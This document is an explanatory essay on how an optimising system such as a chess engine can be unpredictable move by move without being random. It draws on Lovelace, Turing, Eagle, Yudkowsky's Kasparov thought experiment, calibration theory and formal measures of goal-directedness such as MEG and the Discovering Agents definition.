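# Why an optimising system's behaviour can be impossible to anticipate without being random

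## What do "random", "unpredictable" and "optimising" mean?

An optimising system is a machine, program or procedure that searches among possible actions or designs and keeps the ones that score best on some measure. A route planner does this with driving time and a chess program with its prospects of winning. Such systems quite often surprise their builders, and people tend to call the surprising behaviour random, often wrongly. A chess program that plays a baffling move has usually not chosen it at random, and it would play the same move again from the same position with the same settings. The move was baffling because nobody watching had worked out where the program's rules led. More calculation can remove that kind of surprise, but no amount of calculation helps to predict the roll of a fair die.

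### Lovelace and Turing on surprise

The question is older than the electronic computer. In the 1830s Charles Babbage planned the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. In her 1843 notes on the design, Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She did not claim that people would know the answers beforehand, and she expected the engine to settle astronomical figures on which the human calculators of her day disagreed.

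Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, took up a variant of her claim, that a machine can never take anyone by surprise, and answered it from experience: "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." He put this down to not calculating enough, or to calculating in a hurry. He might assume, for instance, that the voltage at one point was the same as at another, and forget by the end of the experiment that he had assumed it. Behind the objection he saw a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, namely that a mind which takes in a fact takes in all its consequences at the same moment. (Anyone who has learned the rules of chess and then lost a game knows otherwise.)

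Turing also set up a small program on the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the answers to predict the reply to a number not yet tried. The voltage and the unfinished calculation are slightly different failings, though Turing doesn't distinguish them. In the voltage case he believed something false about the equipment. A person can get every such fact right and still be surprised because they haven't worked out what the facts imply.

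In *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality* (2021), Delacroix objects that Turing answered Lovelace's point about originality with one about surprise, which Lovelace never mentions. Delacroix notes that originality and surprise often occur separately: an unrecognised artist may be original and surprise nobody, while someone who follows instructions to the letter may surprise many people. Turing had linked the two even more closely in a BBC talk, *Can digital computers think?* (1951), where he was inclined to credit a machine with originating something if its program did something interesting "which we had not anticipated". Delacroix replies that by this standard a toddler whose mother cannot anticipate its everyday behaviour would count as original. Her reading of Lovelace seems right, but it doesn't refute Turing's remark about surprise. She calls surprises of his kind "trivial" because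 they come from people's limited ability to store and process data, but a person responsible for what a machine does will care about them whether or not the machine has originated anything.

### Random processes and patternless sequences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness* separates two properties that the word "random" covers, randomness of process and randomness of product.

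A *random process* is one whose past does not determine its result, so even the fullest description of that past gives only a probability for each possible result. The usual example is the toss of an idealised fair coin. Some philosophers hold that physics determines how a real coin lands, so radioactive decay is a safer example. Whether a result is random in this sense depends on how it came about. A coin lying heads up looks the same whether someone tossed it or placed it that way.

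Product randomness means that the result itself, usually a long sequence of outcomes, has no pattern. Mathematicians measure this by the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence, called its Kolmogorov complexity. A one-line program can print a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but the shortest program for a million patternless digits is roughly as long as the digits themselves. Counting how often each digit occurs is too weak a test. For example, writing the whole numbers in binary (0, 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on) one after another gives 011011100... In the long run, every block of digits in this sequence appears as often as every other block of the same length, yet anyone who knows the rule can work out the digit at any position.

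The Stanford philosopher Thomas Icard observes that a chance process may produce an object that is not random, and that there may be ways of getting random objects other than by chance. A fair coin lands heads twenty times running about once in a million attempts, and that run has an obvious pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the opposite case with the baker's transformation, a mathematical rule that works like kneading dough. The rule stretches a square to twice its width and half its height, cuts off the right half, stacks it on the left half, and repeats. At each step, a given point lies in either the left or the right half of the square. For almost every starting point, the sequence of lefts and rights has the statistics of a fair coin, although the rule involves no chance. The sequence lists, in order, the binary digits of the point's original horizontal position.

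A *pseudo-random generator* strictly speaking has neither property. It starts from a number, the seed, and applies a fixed rule repeatedly to produce numbers that look patternless. A toy version multiplies the last number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. From the seed 7 it gives 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, and after sixteen steps it is back at 7. (Odd and even numbers alternate, which is the sort of flaw that statistical tests look for.) The Mersenne Twister, a generator in real use, repeats only after 2<sup>19937</sup> − 1 steps, a number about six thousand digits long. Its output passes many tests for patternlessness but still has a short description, which is the program together with its seed. Turing had already noticed that an observer normally can't tell a machine with a random element from one that takes its choices from the digits of pi.

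### Unpredictable to whom?

Unpredictability, unlike randomness, depends on the observer as well as the process. In *Randomness is Unpredictability*, Eagle (2005) treats a prediction as the probabilities a particular predictor gives to the system's possible later states, based on what it can discern of the system's state, the theory it has and its computing power. At one extreme, Eagle puts Laplace's eighteenth-century idea of an intelligence that knows every force and position, and at the other a fungus, for which almost everything is random.

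How far ahead an observer can predict the kneaded dough depends on how precisely they know the starting position. Each further step requires one more binary digit of that position, which doubles the precision needed. A measurement good to one part in 1,024 is enough to foresee ten steps, while twenty steps require about one part in a million. Systems in which small differences at the start grow in this way are called *chaotic*, and the weather is a familiar example.

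Digital computers mostly avoid this sensitivity to tiny differences. Turing pointed out that shifting one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later. He contrasted this with machines that move between distinct states, where reasonably accurate knowledge of the state now gives reasonably accurate knowledge of it any number of steps later. But the Manchester computer had about 10<sup>50,000</sup> possible states, too many for anyone to write out in a table what followed from each. Predicting its behaviour therefore meant carrying out the steps, and doing so faster than the machine if the prediction was to arrive in time.

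Philosophers and computer scientists use the term *logical uncertainty* for being unsure what follows from facts one already has because one has not done the computation. Someone who knows exactly how pi is defined may not know whether its thousandth decimal is a 7. They can sensibly give that a probability of one in ten, but this probability describes their own uncertainty rather than any chance in pi. They could improve the estimate by arithmetic alone, without observing anything new about the world. The digit is therefore *anticipable* within a minute for an observer with a computer, but not for one with only a pencil.

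A forecaster is *calibrated* when events happen about as often as her probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which she gave a 70 per cent chance. One person could be calibrated about both kinds of uncertainty, such as coin tosses and unseen digits of pi. The two sets of forecasts would look alike, but further calculation would improve only the forecasts about pi.

Eagle himself would not keep randomness and unpredictability apart. He defines an event E as random, for a predictor who uses a theory T, when the evidence about the present state makes no difference to its probability:

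P(E | T and the evidence) = P(E | T).

On Eagle's account, an event is unpredictable if it is anything less than certain, and random only if the evidence is no help at all in predicting it. This fits how some scientists use the word. Ecologists treat rainfall as a random input, and geneticists speak of random mating, without supposing that physics leaves either of them open. But under this definition, a chance process and a fully determined one both count as random whenever the best available theory is no help in predicting either, which obscures whether the surprise came from chance or from the observer's limits. Reserving "random" for chance processes avoids this problem. The two usages differ less often than one might expect, since Eagle also denies that a stronger chess player's unforeseen moves are random.

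### Objectives, optimisers and policies

An *objective* is the score, reward or test used to rank a system's results. In chess, a win ranks above a draw, and a draw above a loss.

An *optimiser* is a process that selects actions or designs because they rank high on an objective, as a route planner does when it compares several roads and returns the quickest. A *policy* is the rule that gives a system's action in each situation, for example "heat on below 19 degrees, heat off above 21". A policy may include chance. A sensible player of rock-paper-scissors picks each move with probability one third, because random play is the best policy for the objective. A system can therefore optimise and act randomly at the same time.

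A thermostat and a chess engine both have policies that serve a goal, but they arrive at their actions differently. The thermostat applies a rule that an engineer chose, without comparing possible actions. A typical chess engine lists the legal moves, follows each through the opponent's possible replies and its own answers to them, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best score if the opponent replies well. Its designers wrote the procedure and the scoring, but in most positions they have never considered which move the procedure will select.

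### Five systems compared

The table compares these two with a coin, a pseudo-random generator and a double pendulum, which is one rod hanging from the end of another. A double pendulum that starts with a hard swing moves chaotically, and the eye cannot follow its lower rod for long.

| System | Is chance involved? | Can an observer foresee the next step? | Can an observer foresee the end state? |
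|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | Yes | No; one half for each side is the best forecast | Not the sequence, but the share of heads will settle near one half |
| Pseudo-random generator | No, once the seed is fixed | Yes, with the program and the seed; without them, hardly better than guessing | It has none: the numbers run through a cycle and repeat |
| Double pendulum | No | A fraction of a second ahead, yes; much further, no | Yes, if there is friction: it hangs straight down, at rest |
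| Thermostat | No | Yes, from the rule and the room temperature | Yes: a room near the set temperature, if the heater can cope |
| Chess engine | Usually none | Sometimes; reliably only by doing comparable calculation | Against a much weaker player, yes: the engine wins |

The coin's entry in the last column is more precise than it may look, because 1,000 tosses of a fair coin give between 469 and 531 heads about 95 times in 100. An observer can therefore predict the total fairly closely while knowing nothing about how the next toss will land. This regularity comes from averaging, and no toss tends to correct the ones before it.

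Like the chess engine, the pendulum involves no chance, takes a path that an onlooker cannot predict, and finishes where the onlooker expected. Reaching a predictable end by an unpredictable route is therefore not enough to show that a system is optimising. Friction drains the pendulum's energy along every path it might take, and no path is selected over another. The chess engine, by contrast, could have lost from the same opening position through legal moves that it examined and rejected.

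## How can two players be equally hard to guess when only one is random?

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, described two chess players whose next move he could predict equally well, although he expected to lose to one and beat the other. The stronger was Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. Yudkowsky played perhaps two games a year and couldn't tell where Kasparov would move next, but he could make some guesses. Kasparov was more likely to open with his king's pawn than with the pawn in front of his king's knight. He would not let Yudkowsky checkmate him on the next move. He would probably not leave his queen where Yudkowsky could take it, unless he was making a sacrifice that Yudkowsky didn't understand.

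Suppose Yudkowsky turns these hunches into a probability for every legal move in any position. Suppose also that he is calibrated, so that Kasparov plays the moves marked 10 per cent about one time in ten. The other player is a computer that picks its moves at random according to these probabilities. If Yudkowsky gives a knight move 30 per cent, the computer plays it 30 per cent of the time. His forecast is therefore the same for both players in every position. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer.

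This randomised copy relies entirely on Yudkowsky's knowledge of chess, but it plays worse than he does because he would always choose the best move he could find, while the copy chooses that move only as often as he expected Kasparov to.

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a later version that replaces Kasparov with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him in a match in 1997. Vingean uncertainty is the state of being unsure of a more capable agent's next action while being confident of the result it will reach. The term comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once proposed a story about a human with amplified intelligence. His editor replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. The entry offers a more hopeful view, because Deep Blue's programmers gave up the ability to foresee its moves but still knew that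 it selected them for their prospects of winning. The idea needs a game in which it is possible to play better than the onlooker, which rules out noughts and crosses if the onlooker has learned the best replies.

### When a surprise is good news

When Yudkowsky sees a move he thought improbable, he is dismayed if Kasparov made it and pleased if the copy did. A small example shows why both reactions make sense.

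Suppose a player must choose between a quiet move and a queen sacrifice. The quiet move wins 60 per cent of the time. The sacrifice wins 90 per cent of the time if it is sound and 10 per cent if it is not, and you think there is one chance in ten that it is sound. A strong engine can work out whether the sacrifice is sound and plays it only if it is. You therefore expect the engine to sacrifice with a probability of 10 per cent, and the randomised copy sacrifices at random with the same probability. The same substitute finishes the game for both, so later skill doesn't affect the comparison. The table gives the chance of winning, based on what you know.

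| Player | Before the move | After the quiet move | After the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 63% | 60% | 90% |
| Randomised copy | 56% | 60% | 18% |

You would play the quiet move yourself and win 60 per cent of the time, a rate between the engine's and the copy's. The sacrifice was equally improbable from either player, but it raises the engine's prospects and ruins the copy's. Arbital explains that the engine plays a move only if it has rated that move above every alternative, so an unexpected choice suggests that you rated the move too low. The copy's choice depended on your rating and a random draw, so it gives you no new information about the move.

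This reasoning assumes that the engine is seldom wrong. If it misjudged one in ten such sacrifices, whether sound or unsound, it would play them 18 per cent of the time, and only half of those it played would be sound. Its chance of winning after a sacrifice would be 50 per cent, below the 58 per cent you expected beforehand. The more often a player errs, the more likely it is that an unexpected move is a mistake rather than a brilliant choice.

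### Why the forecasts can disagree about the result

Something is odd about holding these beliefs about Kasparov and the copy together. The rules of chess determine the winner from the moves alone, and the probability of a whole game is the product of the probabilities of its moves, each given the moves before it:

P(m<sub>1</sub>, m<sub>2</sub>, ..., m<sub>n</sub>) = P(m<sub>1</sub>) × P(m<sub>2</sub> | m<sub>1</sub>) × ... × P(m<sub>n</sub> | m<sub>1</sub>, ..., m<sub>n−1</sub>).

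If your forecasts for Kasparov and the copy agree in every position, and you play the same way against both, these products agree too. Every possible game is then equally probable against either opponent, so you should expect to win equally often against both. You can expect to lose to Kasparov and beat the copy only if you haven't multiplied out the probabilities.

Nobody can multiply out the move forecasts, because there are far too many possible games. People instead base their beliefs about how the game will end mainly on Kasparov's record. Suppose that at each turn you unknowingly put a total of 5 per cent on moves that are in fact blunders. The copy then has a probability of 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 13 per cent, of avoiding every blunder over 40 moves. Your forecasts imply the same figure for Kasparov, but you believe he is much more likely than that to avoid them all. The error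 is in the forecasts of single moves. You would take the 5 per cent off the blunders if you knew which moves they were. The position and the rules already determine that, and you lack only the calculation, so this is logical uncertainty.

### Ten pairs of doors

An observer who calculates perfectly but doesn't know enough about the world can also find two players equally hard to guess. Suppose a corridor has ten pairs of doors. In each pair, one door is safe and the other ends the journey, and somebody tossed a fair coin for each pair to decide which. An expert knows which doors are safe. Another traveller tosses a coin at each pair to choose a door. You don't know which doors are safe, so you give each door a 1/2 probability of being chosen, whichever traveller is choosing.

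The expert is certain to get through. The coin-tosser gets through with probability (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or once in 1,024 attempts. This time you can calculate the probability of every route, and each of the 1,024 possible routes is equally probable for both travellers. These results are consistent because survival depends on the doors as well as the route. At a single pair of doors, the probabilities are as follows.

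| What happens | Expert | Coin-tosser |
|---|---|---|
| Picks A, and A is safe | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Picks A, and B is safe | 0 | 1/4 |
| Picks B, and A is safe | 0 | 1/4 |
| Picks B, and B is safe | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In both columns the two rows for "Picks A" add up to 1/2, so someone who records only the choices can't tell the travellers apart. But only the expert's choice *depends* on which door is safe.

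Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, analysed a problem of the same form for AI systems that learn by predicting what an expert will do. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model has learned from an expert who knows where the prize is, and it gives each box 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly infers that the prize is there. Now let the model choose for itself by drawing from its forecast. If it treats its own draw as though the expert had made it, it becomes certain that the prize is in whichever box it happened to pick. The researchers call this a self-delusion. Writing θ for the place of the prize and do(a) for an action chosen without knowledge of that place, they distinguish

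P(θ = a | a) = 1, and P(θ = a | do(a)) = 1/2.

The left-hand expression applies to the expert's choice and the right-hand one to the model's own draw.

Ortega and colleagues also note that the randomised copy need not always do so badly. Under broad conditions, a model that draws its actions from its forecasts, and learns only from the results of those actions, comes to act like the expert. This would happen in the corridor if a single coin toss had made the same side safe at every pair. Anyone who survived the first pair would then know which side was safe for the rest, so a copy that updated its forecast would get through half the time. When each pair has its own toss, the copy learns nothing about the next pair by surviving one, so it gets through only once in 1,024 attempts.

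The same reasoning works when you have an opinion about the doors and the expert is fallible. Suppose you think door B is safe with probability 10 per cent, and an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time, whichever door is safe, picks B. Bayes' rule gives

P(B safe | expert picks B) = (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.095 / 0.140 ≈ 0.68.

Your confidence in B should rise from 10 to 68 per cent. If a coin had picked B, your confidence would stay at 10 per cent, because the coin would be just as likely to pick B if A were safe.

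You expect the expert to pick B 14 per cent of the time, so a copy that chooses at random using your forecast would also pick B 14 per cent of the time. Seeing the copy's choice wouldn't change your 10 per cent estimate that B is safe. Over many such choices, the expert would be safe 95 per cent of the time, you would be safe 90 per cent of the time by always taking A, and the copy would be safe 79 per cent of the time. As in chess, the copy does worse than the person whose forecasts it uses.

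### Is a predictable result enough?

A program that picks uniformly at random among its legal moves is hard to predict move by move, but the result of the game is easy to predict because the program loses to almost anyone. Each bizarre move gives its opponent more reason to expect a win. Like a pendulum, the program reaches a predictable end without optimising anything.

An optimiser and a random player respond differently when the objective changes. In one variant of chess, the winner is whoever first gets rid of all their pieces. A strong engine given this objective would play quite different moves and still win, while a program that picks at random would keep choosing moves the same way. How often it won would depend on how many of the possible games are wins under the new rules. Similarly, if someone moves the safe doors and tells the expert, the expert takes a new route and arrives,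 but the coin-tosser's chance is still 1 in 1,024.

### How much does calibration ask?

Yudkowsky noted that calibration is easy to achieve. If Kasparov has 37 legal moves, giving each a probability of 1/37 is perfectly calibrated, since he will play exactly one of them. The thought experiment doesn't depend on how good the forecast is. A copy that draws its moves from the 1/37 forecast plays at random, so its loss might seem unremarkable. A better forecaster separates strong moves from weak ones more sharply, so the copy plays better, but it becomes the same player as Kasparov only when the forecaster can name every move with certainty. Whether one must therefore equal a player in order to predict it is a separate dispute.

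Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, explain what calibration guarantees by comparing real outcomes with outcomes drawn at random from the forecasts, as the randomised copy's moves are. A forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when no test that uses only the forecast probability and the outcome can tell the two apart. For example, if it rains on 30 per cent of all days, a forecaster who says "30 per cent" every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who gives each day's true chance of rain.

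Researchers can set a stricter standard than calibration by using tests that take in more information. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) defines a forecast as good relative to a chosen class of tests, each of which takes a case and its outcome and returns yes or no. Every test in the class must return yes almost equally often for real outcomes and for outcomes drawn from the forecast. In chess, such a test might check whether a move loses a piece within ten turns, given the position. Yudkowsky's forecasts would fail this test, because the copy's moves would lose pieces far more often than Kasparov's. The forecasts can still be calibrated, because calibration doesn't require passing tests that use the board position.

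This also clears up a slip in Yudkowsky's original argument, though the argument doesn't depend on it. He wrote that the copy would sometimes make dreadful moves that the real Kasparov would never make, such as opening with the pawn in front of the king's knight. But if he were sure that Kasparov would never play a move, he should have given it a probability of zero, and then the copy would never play it either.

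Suppose there are 1,000 positions, each with one wild-looking move to which Yudkowsky gives 2 per cent. The move is sound in 20 of them, and Kasparov plays it in exactly those 20, so the forecast is calibrated. The copy plays each wild move with 2 per cent probability, whether or not it is sound. It therefore also plays about 20, but on average only 0.4 of them are sound and 19.6 are not. Kasparov would never make the other 980 moves, but Yudkowsky gave them 2 per cent each because he couldn't tell them from the 20 sound ones.

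### Does Eagle's definition make the expert random?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson put a similar case to Eagle, who holds that an event is random when the evidence is no help in predicting it. In Williamson's case, someone regularly loses to a far superior chess player and can anticipate only the most obvious moves. Eagle's definition seems to make the moves the loser fails to anticipate random.

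Eagle denies this on several grounds. Someone who believes that the opponent reasons and plans will not accept any theory on which the play is entirely random. He also argues that the relevant predictor is a community rather than an individual, and that the community includes the opponent, who can predict his own play. Finally, the loser can often go over the game afterwards and see the strategy, whereas no later analysis of a truly random event improves anyone's predictions.

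These answers are convincing for a human opponent, but the corridor is harder for Eagle. Even if you are certain that the expert reasons and plans, your best forecast for each door is still 1/2, and you have no evidence to improve it. The appeal to the community solves this, since the expert could tell the others which door comes next. But if the expert belongs to no community that shares the knowledge, Eagle's definition counts both the expert's and the coin-tosser's choices as random, even though a sensible person would bet on the expert and against the coin-tosser. The appeal is also hard to apply to chess engines. Often a human can foresee an engine's move only by running the engine, and Eagle excludes as "cheating" a prediction that merely uses a system to simulate itself. It is unclear whether running a second copy of the program counts as cheating in this sense.

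Eagle could answer that his definition does distinguish the two players if we apply it to the choice and the door together, rather than to the choice alone. "The expert picks door A" has a probability of 1/2, but "the expert picks the safe door" has a probability of 1, so by his definition it is not random. For the coin-tosser, both events have a probability of 1/2.

### What if the moves pass every test for randomness?

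Cryptography seems to offer a stronger argument for treating unpredictability as randomness. A generator's output is *next-bit unpredictable* if no efficient program that sees the first part of it can guess the next bit noticeably more than half the time. Here "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A more demanding requirement is that no efficient program of any kind can tell the output from truly random bits. As Reyzin, in *Notes for BU CAS CS 538*, a set of lecture notes on cryptography, proves, the two requirements are equivalent. (The notes add a historical correction: the theorem usually carries the name of Andrew Yao and the date 1982, but it isn't in his paper of that year. Reyzin understands that Yao found a proof later and never published it.)

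One half of the proof is easy, since anyone who can predict a bit can use the prediction as a test. The other half assumes that some test returns yes for 60 per cent of a generator's 100-bit strings but only 50 per cent of random ones. We can apply this test to mixed strings, which start with bits from the generator and continue with random bits. As the generator's part grows one bit at a time from 0 to 100, the rate of yes answers rises by 10 percentage points overall, so at least one of the 100 steps must raise it by 0.1 points or more.

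The strings on either side of that step differ only in where one bit comes from. To predict this bit, a program guesses its value, puts the guess in the string, fills the rest with random bits and runs the test. It keeps the guess if the result is yes and reverses it if the result is no. If the change goes the other way, it does the opposite. The program is right at least 50.1 per cent of the time, which is enough to break next-bit unpredictability once we apply the same reasoning to strings of every length.

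If an optimiser's actions are unpredictable enough, an observer with limited computing power who sees only the actions cannot tell them from random ones. With fresh coin tosses for every pair of doors, the expert's ten choices form a perfectly random string, and even unlimited computing power would find no pattern in it. But an observer who also sees the doors can check whether the traveller got through, which always happens with the expert and happens with the coin-tosser once in 1,024 attempts. This is consistent with the theorem, as is the fact that someone who has a generator's seed can run the program and recognise its output.

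In chess the test needs no hidden information, because the moves and the rules show who won. This lets us apply the method of mixed strings. Suppose Kasparov always beats you in a game of 40 moves and the copy never does. Now suppose Kasparov plays the opening moves and the copy plays the rest. As Kasparov's part grows from 0 moves to 40, one move at a time, your opponent's chance of winning rises from 0 to 1, so at some step it rises by at least 1/40. At that point Kasparov's move is measurably better than one drawn at random from your forecast. A computer with a good model of your replies could detect this by playing out each candidate move many times, with the copy making the later moves, and you could use the results to improve your forecast. In the corridor, no amount of calculation would help you unless you could look at the doors.

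### A player that randomises on purpose

Some optimisers do choose at random, like a sensible player of rock-paper-scissors. Game theorists call this a *mixed strategy*, and Eagle notes that it is the best choice in many games where players have incomplete information about each other. Bluffing in poker is a familiar example.

In a simplified poker hand, there are 100 chips in the pot. Half the time Anna holds cards that are sure to win, and half the time cards that are sure to lose. She can bet 100 chips or decline, and if she bets, Ben must either match the bet or give up the pot. If she never bluffs, Ben learns to give up whenever she bets, and she makes 50 chips a hand on average. If she always bluffs, he learns to match every bet, and she still averages 50.

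Anna's best plan is to bet every winning hand and toss a coin for each losing one, bluffing on heads. A third of her bets are then bluffs. When Ben matches a bet, he gains 200 chips a third of the time and loses 100 two thirds of the time, so on average he gains nothing, the same as if he gave up. Anna averages 75 chips a hand whatever he does.

Even Anna doesn't know in advance whether she will bluff on her next losing hand. A copy that saw her cards and bet at random, using the probabilities in a correct forecast of her play, would do just as well as she does, because the forecast for a losing hand is the probability with which she chooses to bluff. A forecaster who can't see her cards can say only that she bets three hands in four. A copy built on this forecast would bet with that same probability whatever cards it held. Half its bets would be bluffs, and it would make only 50 chips a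 hand once Ben responded by matching every bet.

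## How can aimed behaviour be told from accident?

Someone who sees Kasparov make a strange move can infer from his record of winning that the move was probably good. An unfamiliar machine has no such record. If it does something strange and gets a useful result, an observer needs another way to judge whether it acted because the action would lead to that result or got there by accident.

### The intentional stance

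The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we may ascribe a goal to a system so far as doing so helps us predict its behaviour, as summarised in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024). He called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. Someone who assumes that a chess engine is trying to win can rule out most of its legal moves without knowing anything about its program. But assuming that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't help anyone predict its motion.

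In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) finds the stance increasingly useful for AI agents, though not for calculators. Levine observes that when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. The standard is still loose because it doesn't specify how much a goal has to help, or compared with what. Researchers have tried several ways to make it precise.

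### Counting bits

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed measuring how small a target a system hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by the supposed goal, count those at least as good as the one the system reached, and divide by the total. The score in bits is

bits = −log<sub>2</sub>(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

Each extra bit halves the size of the target. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a later essay, gives the example of a system that reaches the second best of eight outcomes, which scores −log<sub>2</sub>(2/8) = 2 bits. Anyone who gets through the ten pairs of doors scores 10 bits, even by guessing with a coin, so a single result can't distinguish skill from luck.

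Counting outcomes also treats them all as equally likely, which is often wrong. Divide the inside of a bowl into 1,024 equal patches and rank them by height, lowest first. A marble resting at the bottom scores 10 bits, yet almost any marble dropped into the bowl ends up there. The later essay therefore uses a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system doesn't act or takes some standard action:

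bits = −log<sub>2</sub> P(an outcome at least as good, by default).

If the default is a marble rolling freely, the marble at the bottom scores almost nothing. But the score then depends heavily on the choice of default. One reader commenting on the essay noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and argued that finding the right default is basically the whole problem. Another objected that nothing would count as an optimiser to someone who knew everything, since no result would surprise them. The reply was that the default should describe what would happen with no optimiser present, whatever else you know. That answers the objection, but it isn't always clear what removing the optimiser would mean. Random legal moves are a natural default for a chess engine, but it is much harder to think of one for a company.

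A high score doesn't mean the task was hard, either. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay imagined writing ten million binary digits in which every digit matches its neighbours. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, although a few lines of code would do it. Far more strings would play as a pleasant song, so writing one scores fewer bits, even though it is much harder. Another reader considered an AI that has to stop a coin from landing heads. It can score only about 1 bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a power plant around a star to keep checking that the coin is gone.

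A third reader's objection matters more for telling aim from accident. Suppose we know that any optimiser at work would reach at least 100 bits. A result of 10 bits is then evidence *against* an optimiser, although chance does that well only once in 1,024 attempts. It isn't enough to show that a result is improbable by accident. We have to compare its probability under both explanations:

P(result | aimed) ÷ P(result | accident).

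A ratio above 1 favours aim, and a ratio below 1 favours accident.

### The mouse and the cheese

MacDermott and colleagues built a measure called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which amounts to the average logarithm of such a ratio. By this measure, a system is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict its actions better by assuming it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

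To apply this, we need to know what pursuing a goal imperfectly would look like. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For each level of success, the researchers take the policy with the highest entropy among those that reach it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected score on the goal. At β = 0 the choice is purely random. As β grows, the policy picks the best action more and more reliably, and if β is negative it favours the worst. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real system best:

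MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E[log P<sub>β</sub>(action | situation) − log(1/n)].

Here n is the number of available actions, and E is the average over what the system actually does. For several decisions, the terms add up.

In one example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. It scores +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best-fitting β is about 0.69, at which the predicted mouse also reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, while a random guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The difference is 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information for natural logarithms (one bit is about 0.69 nats).

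| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| Always | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.19 |
| Never | 0.69 |

A score of 0.19 from one trip is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over repeated trips. Ten trips by the 80 per cent mouse would typically favour the explanation that it is aiming for the cheese over pure chance by about seven to one.

In the last row, a mouse that never gets the cheese scores as high as one that always does. This is because MacDermott and colleagues measure how unlikely it is that the performance is an accident, and reliably missing the cheese is no more accidental than reliably finding it. Similarly, a chess player who loses every game as fast as possible is probably trying to lose. They note that one could put a minus sign on any score earned by doing worse than random. Without the sign, a high score shows that the cheese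 matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it.

The measure also needs a candidate goal. If none is known, a computer can search a family of goals for the one that best predicts the system's behaviour. But if the family is too broad, the result is meaningless, because any system that never acts at random perfectly fits the goal "do exactly what this system does". The researchers avoid this by defining goals over things such as position or cheese, not over actions. The risk then is that those things leave out the system's actual goal, which would make the score misleadingly low.

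Even a sensible family of candidate goals can produce the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid to a goal region without falling off a cliff. The best policy scored 37.8 when the goal region was one square and 21.4 when it was two. The score fell because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence of aim. When a computer chose the goal instead, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every size of region. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour better than the real goal did.

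### What if the cheese moves?

Suppose the cheese is always on the right and a mouse always turns right. The mouse scores the full 0.69, but it may only be able to turn right. Watching it for longer won't show whether it is seeking the cheese, because it would turn right in either case, so we have to move the cheese to find out.

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets its price to maximise profit with a rock that happens to block a pipe. The firm would change its price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock blocks the pipe as well as one chosen for the purpose, but it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider.

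In one example, a mouse stands on ice and slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose one time in four. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90 per cent, so a mouse that heads right gets it 70 per cent of the time. An experimenter can move the cheese, or make the ice so slippery that the mouse slips three times in four. On the slipperier ice, the mouse should head left, away from the cheese, to get it 70 per cent of the time. A mouse that simply runs towards the smell would pass the test with the moved cheese but fail the one with the slipperier ice.

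The mouse must be able to find out about the change, for example over repeated trials. If the experimenter alters the ice after the mouse has settled on its policy, the mouse's failure to adapt shows only that it didn't know about the change.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent. Levine imagines wiring one to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that when the room cools, the thermostat switches on the air conditioner and makes the room colder still. Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* does count as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a policy to earn more reward. After training, the fixed policy usually can't adapt, but retraining in a changed environment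 would produce a different one. An action can therefore be aimed, in the sense that training selected it for its effect, even if the finished system would repeat it where it doesn't have that effect.

MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, criticise that paper's approach for giving a yes-or-no answer and for depending on which parts of the world the modeller labels as changeable mechanisms. They concede that their own score describes a system only under the conditions in which it was observed, and suggest combining the two approaches by recomputing the score after a change. This seems better than using either approach alone, because the score measures how strong the evidence is and the change rules out explanations that observation alone can't.

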